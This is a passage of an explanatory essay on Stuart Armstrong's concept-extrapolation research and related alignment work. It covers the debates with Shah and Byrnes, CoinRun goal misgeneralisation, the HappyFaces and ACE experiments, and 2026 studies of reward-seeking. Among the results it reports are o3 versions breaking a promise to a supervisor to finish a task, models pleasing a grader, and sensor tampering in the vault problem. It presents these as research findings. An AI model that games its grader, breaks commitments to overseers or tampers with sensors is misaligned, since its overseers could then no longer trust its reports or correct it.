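The theorem doesn't apply directly to the rube factory, where training supplies the scores and so fixes their sign. It applies when Armstrong uses what people do or say to reject a candidate, since answering a question is also behaviour. He acknowledged this to Filan, and said that people's statements are evidence about their values only if we assume some connection between the two. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. People must share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else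 wants and where that person is being irrational.

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong tried to supply such assumptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people build in the right assumptions, definitions and method of combining the results. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes this method, in which the AI sorts simple preferences of the form "A is better than B" by meta-level and works from the top down, revising its procedure after each level. For example, a general dislike of random reversals could take effect before the AI considered any preference about bank balances.

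Armstrong's replies to Filan assume some general knowledge of how human values usually behave, but I don't think that makes them circular. Armstrong compared the problem to induction, where scientists also have to assume that the laws of nature won't change at an arbitrary date. The comparison is only partly fair, because a scientist who extrapolates badly will eventually see a prediction fail. An AI can't learn from observation that it has extended "happiness" wrongly unless it already knows whose objections count.

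### A guarantee that would prove too much

A group of alignment researchers tried to show that one ambitious kind of extrapolation is impossible. They were responding to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had asked how to make an AI report what it knows in human terms. In its example, a predictor forecasts what the cameras in a vault will show. A second program, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "is the diamond in the vault?" People can label the correct answers only in easy cases.

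Suppose an automatic method always produced a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter is safe, meaning it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it generalises, meaning it answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

1. People label the easy cases, and the method returns a reporter that is right about at least one further case.
2. The researchers add the new cases to the easy ones. No false "yes" has got in, so the larger set is as reliable as the original.
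3. They train a new predictor and run the method on the larger set, which must add at least one more case.
4. As long as they can keep finding suitable predictors, the process has no stopping point short of a classifier that answers every case correctly, however strange.

The researchers find this conclusion unbelievable. In strange enough cases people revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they value. But the training data contained only neutral questions about diamonds and vaults, so the information about values would have had no source. They think a method that stopped extrapolating in time would have the same problem, because knowing when a concept is no longer adequate also requires knowing what people want it for.

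In their best example, a surgical robot turns someone's pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ is healthy, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. A mirror-imaged diamond is still a good diamond, and moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond does no harm. An AI that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to know that it can safely extrapolate over rotation but not reflection. The owner could discover the problem by asking whether the dog will be able to eat, but an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't think to ask.

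The researchers say they have no formal proof of impossibility, and their readers found several gaps in their argument. A classifier can keep improving forever without ever covering every case. For example, suppose a classifier decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, but works only on short ones. One can always improve it by deleting a blank space from the end of an essay and classifying the rest. Each round extends it to essays with one more trailing space, but it never learns to handle a long essay without them. The guarantee of safety also has to be perfect, because if each round had an independent 1% chance of letting in a false "yes", the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be only 37%.

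Other readers objected that iteration adds no evidence. An ideal learner would extract everything from the labelled cases the first time, and couldn't learn more from answers it generates itself. The researchers agreed, and said this was why the result looked so suspicious. But they didn't think it settled how far a learner could extrapolate from the original labels, since the rounds might be a slow way of working out what those labels already imply.

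The most important reply for Armstrong is that a system may answer "ambiguous". It doesn't need to decide whether a diamond taken apart and rebuilt molecule by molecule is the same diamond, because it can choose plans that leave the diamond in the vault. Similarly, if all the licensed pilots in the training data were experienced and all the unlicensed ones were not, a system could decline to judge an experienced foreign pilot without a local licence. It would still need some reason to treat licences and experience, rather than the pilots' names, as the relevant features. If it guesses wrongly and declines too often, it becomes less useful but not less safe. The argument therefore counts against guaranteed extrapolation to everything from neutral data alone, but Armstrong doesn't propose such a guarantee or a restriction to neutral data.

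### Does a safe AI need to extrapolate values?

Even if safe extrapolation is possible, developers might manage without it. Some researchers hope to build a powerful AI that can safely do a limited task, such as Yudkowsky's example of copying a strawberry, and add human values later. Armstrong argued against this plan in 2021. A powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world, so people want it to avoid "large" and "dangerous" effects, and only human values determine which effects those are. Suppose the AI calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would be a much smaller effect if measured by the mass displaced, but nobody wants the AI to kill people to correct the orbits. The AI would also have to judge situations unlike any in its training, even if only to avoid them.

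In a follow-up post, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* (2021), Armstrong concluded that a full understanding of value extrapolation is necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. He considered it almost sufficient because an AI skilled at handling splintering would need only some basic information about human values to start from. Commenters mentioned problems that seem to have little to do with values, such as ordinary bugs or a trained model that ends up with an internal goal its developers never chose. Those seem like real exceptions, since a good extrapolation method doesn't help if the AI doesn't use it.

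Most of the argument was about whether alignment depends on safe extrapolation. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that any safe AI will contain some information about human values, but thought this a weak conclusion because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained plenty. He saw no reason why an AI should need all of human values, including the exotic philosophical cases, when it could act as a well-motivated assistant would. Armstrong asked what the AI should do if its actions would decide which of two new AI designs people deploy, and both would lead to unprecedented situations. Shah said that it should explain the consequences and ask people which they prefer. If their answer depends on the order of the questions, it should ask how they would like to be asked. If that fails too, it can choose at random or take an average. He thought that failures from not knowing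 all of human values were unlikely to come up, could be solved by deferring to people, or didn't matter very much.

Byrnes made a similar case by comparing the difficulty of two requests. Alice might ask her assistant to help as much as possible, avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and do nothing when in doubt, which seems feasible. Or she might ask the assistant to turn her preferences into a formula and maximise it in every possible situation, however bizarre, which is very hard and much more likely to end badly. Byrnes thinks an AI could learn a decent concept of uncontroversial behaviour by watching a lot of YouTube videos. More complicated norms would take more videos, but making the AI want to follow them would take no extra work. He would have the AI reject any plan that resembles "I'm causing destruction" by more than 1%, and do nothing if no plan passes. People would then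 have to keep it away from jobs in which doing nothing is dangerous, such as running the electric grid.

Armstrong's objection to Byrnes is that behaviour can look typical but work by untypical means. For example, an AI might make an ordinary explanatory video whose colour scheme happens to hypnotise the one person it needs to convince. A commenter replied that this assumes people grade the AI's behaviour from outside. Byrnes proposed that the AI check the whole plan as it understands it, including the hypnosis. This check would catch the hypnotic video if the AI's concept of acceptable conduct is sound. Another reader doubted that the concept would be sound if the AI also searches for plans that pass the test, because such a search tends to find plans that satisfy the stated criteria but violate unstated ones.

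Byrnes's AI also has to notice when a plan leads into an unfamiliar situation. This is the first step of Armstrong's procedure, and Byrnes keeps it but drops most of the extrapolation. He said that much of his thinking had come from the posts on splintering.

### Deferring to people

Armstrong argued against Shah that the benefit of asking for feedback comes mostly from the AI's good motives. An AI that wanted only to satisfy a rule about getting feedback could fill the universe with pseudo-humans who always give it. Even a well-meaning AI has to know when to ask. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is normally a pointless question, but not if there is a cat between the robot and the wall. Armstrong thinks asking the right questions in the right way is much easier for an AI that already knows what people value, and may be impossible for one that doesn't.

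A commenter answered that Alice can help Bob without knowing his extrapolated values, and could probably help an alien without causing a catastrophe. Armstrong didn't think she could help a sufficiently alien one, because without a theory of its mind she would just be projecting human assumptions onto what it did and said. The commenter replied that she would start by learning that theory and be very conservative until she had, and saw no reason to think it unlearnable, despite the theorem about Occam's razor. The theorem leaves this possibility open because it only rules out learning from behaviour and simplicity alone. Alice may be able to bring other assumptions, though they might not suit the alien.

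By then the two sides were closer than the phrase "necessary and almost sufficient" suggests. In his follow-up, Armstrong accepts that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, as long as it has enough "structural assumptions" to work out the ones it needs. They still disagree about whether a procedure for asking people can be one of those assumptions, or works only in an AI that is already mostly aligned. Armstrong also suggested combining this procedure with other methods of learning values, which would make the AI well-motivated enough to use feedback properly.

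Shah's assistant resembles what alignment researchers call a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it when it has generalised badly. Armstrong told AXRP that corrigibility is itself an extrapolated concept. People know what a well-intentioned human assistant is like, and researchers want to extend the idea to something far more intelligent than its employer. But he considers corrigibility quite different from concept extrapolation as a method. Many corrigibility proposals, including some of his earlier ones, replace one goal with another and have to prevent the problems this usually causes. In concept extrapolation, the AI starts with a process for extending its values, so in hindsight its changes look like those of an agent that was gradually learning what its goal had been.

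Deferring to people also assumes they are worth deferring to. One of Shah's critics described a world in which persuasive AI-written arguments circulate freely. Unless an AI can tell sincere philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, its user will either read the arguments and be taken in, or avoid them and be cut off from everyone else's thinking. Shah hoped the AI could warn about one-sided arguments and offer counterarguments, but the critic replied that the counterarguments might be just as manipulative. People might also ask their AIs to make them more loyal to a cause, because loyalty brings status, and so lock in values they would otherwise have outgrown.

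Shah didn't deny these dangers, but he thought most of them were not cases of an AI failing to know what people want. He put the existential risk from AI persuasion at about one in a thousand, assuming a 10% risk from AIs that don't try to do what people want. The critic thought the risk from such AIs was at most five times the risk from persuasion. Shah called his own figures "very fake numbers", and neither of them had data. He conceded that people who are unsure what they value are easier to threaten. For instance, they can't dismiss a threat to torture simulated people as something that doesn't matter or that other goods could outweigh. Fuller knowledge of human values would help against such threats in a way that a merely obedient assistant would not.

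## What have experiments shown, and where does related work stand in 2026?

Armstrong regarded how hard it is to extend a goal safely as an empirical question. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past lava and monsters to collect a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they ran to the right instead of going for the coin. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Getting the coin and getting to the right had earned the same reward on every training level, just as counting red objects and counting cubes did in the rube factory.

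### HappyFaces

In 2022 Aligned AI turned the example of the smiling face and its caption into a public benchmark called HappyFaces. In the labelled pictures, the expression and the word always match. A second, unlabelled set includes some mismatched pictures, and their share of the set is called the mix rate. An entrant's program has to produce two classifiers, one for faces and one for words, without any hint of which features matter or what the mix rate is. One question to a human should then settle which classifier people wanted. The answer applies to every mismatched picture, so it provides more information than a label for a single picture.

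The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on pictures split equally among the four combinations of face and word. A program whose two classifiers both learned the words would get 100% for words and 50% for faces, or 0.75 overall, so only scores above 0.75 mean much. The test is harder at low mix rates because the program sees fewer pictures in which the face and word disagree. One reader, who wanted to use HappyFaces for a hackathon, suggested fixing the mix rate at 10% and asking entrants to beat Aligned AI's score of 0.92.

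Other readers were less sure what the benchmark measured. One thought it mostly tested sorting pictures into groups and had little to do with unfamiliar situations. A program could sort all the pictures into four clusters, find the two that appear in the labelled set, and produce both classifiers by pairing the other two clusters with them in each of the two possible ways. The objection is fair for HappyFaces, which has two features and four distinct combinations, but a deployed system wouldn't have the number of clusters in advance.

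Another reader asked what would stop an entrant from cropping the pictures and training one classifier on the faces and the other on the words. That would count as cheating, because the programmer would be supplying the features. But one commenter pointed out that a customer buying a safety product would want it to contain such knowledge. Aligned AI answered that HappyFaces was a toy version of a tool that would run on top of a system engineers already understood, and help them when the system's features splintered.

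Besides giving the program extra practice, the unlabelled pictures determine which features it has to treat as separate, as in Armstrong's example of the stacked digits.

### Back to the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to the game *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. They then trained a second agent using Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). This agent learned from the training levels which situations brought a reward, then explored 50 levels where the coin was in random places and it received no reward. It moved mainly right and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE used the images from both sets of levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

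At this point the agent could maximise the average of the two candidates, or it could show a person two pictures, one typical of what each candidate scored highly, and ask which was right. In the second version, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels, along with a crude program that made random moves to the right.

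| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a human's choice | 71.70% |

The random program does well because the coin is often on the way. The standard agent's small advantage over it may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turns back and collects the coin.

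Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as more than a fourfold improvement, which is true of the margin over the random program (16.2 points against 3.6). The gain is smaller when measured by missed coins, since the standard agent missed 41% and the better ACE agent 28%, a reduction of a little under a third. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained with the real reward on the new levels, so it's hard to say how many of the remaining misses come from a wrong goal and how many from difficult levels.

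According to the paper's abstract, ACE used no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the averaging agent, but a person gave the better agent the one bit of information that the training data lacked. Both agents also depended on images of the new levels, which the standard agent never saw in training. The averaging agent's task was also fairly easy because it could try for both goals in the same level, whereas in Armstrong's example, happy humans and videos of happy humans compete for the same budget.

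### How ACE separates the candidates

The 2023 paper called ACE proprietary and didn't explain its workings. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a version for classifiers that September. It trains a network with two outputs, called heads, which share most of the network. Both heads have to classify every labelled picture correctly. On the unlabelled pictures, training pushes them apart:

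1. For each picture, the program multiplies the probability that the first head answers "happy" by the probability that the second answers "sad". It does the same for the opposite disagreement.
2. It picks the pictures with the highest values in each direction. The number depends on a lower bound for the mix rate, which someone sets in advance. For a batch of 64 pictures and a bound of 50%, it picks 16 in each direction.
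3. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those pictures and ignores the rest of the batch.

If one head relies slightly more on the mouth and the other on the letters, repeating these steps can widen that difference until the heads learn two separate concepts. The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so the heads aren't forced to differ before they have learned much.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, had already proposed the general plan of learning several classifiers that fit the labels and then choosing one with a little more information. Their method, DivDis, trains the classifier heads to give statistically independent answers on the new pictures, so that one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A competing method, D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains classifiers to disagree as much as possible.

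Suppose that 100 new pictures include ten mismatched ones, five of each kind. A perfect face classifier and a perfect word classifier agree on the other 90. DivDis penalises this pair because their answers are strongly correlated, and D-BAT penalises it because they agree so often. ACE with a bound of 10% gives the pair the best possible score. Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE gives a perfect pair this score whenever the bound is no higher than the true rate for each kind of mismatch. D-BAT does so only at a mix rate of 100%, and DivDis only at the rate that independent features would produce, which is 50% if each feature divides the pictures evenly. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's guarantee is weak, because wrong pairs may score equally well.

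Choosing between the heads can also take more than one bit. *Diversify and Disambiguate* gives a number of randomly chosen, labelled examples that is enough to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 36 labels for a difference of 0.5 and 877 for a difference of 0.1. CoinRun needed only one question because the person saw pictures selected to show the difference and could recognise the intended goal.

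### Results on six data sets

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of images or text, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. With a bound of 10%, ACE did best at a mix rate of 10% but got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above, and badly below that. Users therefore need to know roughly how often the features will predict different labels. The researchers suggest raising the bound until the error on held-out data jumps, but they knew the right answers when they chose their threshold for a jump.

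They also used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that one reader had recommended as a more natural alternative to HappyFaces. Most of its waterbirds appear on water and most of its land birds on land. The original version contains some exceptions even in the labelled data, which makes the task easier in principle. The heads learned only from bird-type labels.

| Method | Type of bird | Background | Type of bird, worst group |
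| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The last column gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. The differences between DivDis and the better version of ACE in identifying birds are within the noise. ACE is clearly better at identifying the background, which nobody labelled. This matters for Armstrong's purposes because he thought getting the right candidate onto the list was harder than choosing from it.

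Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on a version of the vault problem, using small language models. Here the two concepts are "the sensors report that the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is safe", and about 10% of the positive readings in the new data are fake. ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method at ranking real cases above fake ones, without using the fact that there are several sensors, as the best method does. They suggest that ACE could therefore be useful against a system skilled enough to leave no trace of failed tampering.

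### When the decisive cases are missing

All these methods need some unlabelled examples on which the candidates differ. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a study from IBM and the Swiss university EPFL, tested what happens as such examples become rarer. The researchers joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that in training a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. They then varied how many of the unlabelled pictures broke this pattern. D-BAT worked best when all of them broke it, and DivDis when half did. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and with no mismatched pictures the methods can do no better than chance.

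ACE has the same problem, although Benoit and colleagues didn't test for it. If the bound is 10% and there are no mismatched pictures, the heads still have to disagree often enough to meet the bound, so they will disagree about something else. Daniels and colleagues list a related failure among their method's fundamental limits, which is that heads can disagree over irrelevant features as long as they get the labelled pictures right. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to do without a separate unlabelled set, but it is hard to see how that could help when the candidates agree on every training example.

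Even with suitable unlabelled data, the choice of network matters. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could select unlabelled pictures that made one architecture succeed and another perform at chance, then reverse the result with a different selection. Training more than two candidates brought no meaningful improvement, which is discouraging if the intended goal would be the third or tenth candidate. The results somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers assumed that someone would always choose the best candidate.

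That study is independent of Aligned AI, but the teams behind the ACE results in both papers included company researchers. Armstrong and Gorman were still publishing under the company's name in September 2025. At that time, the company had a patent pending on the algorithm and had funded part of the research.

### Pleasing the grader

A similar problem arises when large language models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers, for instance by running tests on its code. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The paper opens with the CoinRun agent, but it cites Langosco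 and colleagues for the example and builds on research into reward and deception. It addresses the same problem as Armstrong without using his idea of splintering.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a reward-seeking model may behave as intended for the wrong reason, such as when it decides against faking its test results only because a grader would probably notice.

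To separate the two goals, the researchers had to make them conflict. A capable model might recognise a conflict described in its prompt as a test, so they changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers one way of writing loops and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. Any difference in how the two copies write loops shows whose preference the model follows. Documents about a single authority had not worked, because models inferred that the other authorities would want the same thing.

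The team checked the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right target, though on three of four tests the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The team then applied it to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences grew as training went on, while conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

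Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Testing only models that believed honesty was rewarded would have made the late version look more honest.

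This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* on a course project that looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. This null result counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the tendency is absent or that the documents are poor.

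### Why more examples may not help

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to add training examples that separate the candidate goals, such as levels with the coin in the middle. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking. The grader scores the new examples too, so a model that predicts the grader correctly still gets full marks. Armstrong had made much the same point about an AI trained on videos, where the wireheading explanation always fits best.

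More varied training could even make things worse. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that diversity favours reward-seeking. Pleasing the grader earns reward in every environment, while a habit such as running to the right earns it only in some. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They study how training selects among traits, whereas Armstrong asks what a concept should mean when its features no longer occur together.

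*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how a trait can spread without being rewarded. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the change in a trait's average depends on how the trait varies with success. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones are long, so half of all answers are long. If training doubles the ratio of good answers to bad ones, the share of long answers rises to (2 × 0.8 + 0.2)/3, or 60%, even though the grader doesn't score length.

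In a small simulation with a real training algorithm, the unrewarded trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The equation closely matched both changes. If none of the available answers had the trait, its frequency could not change.
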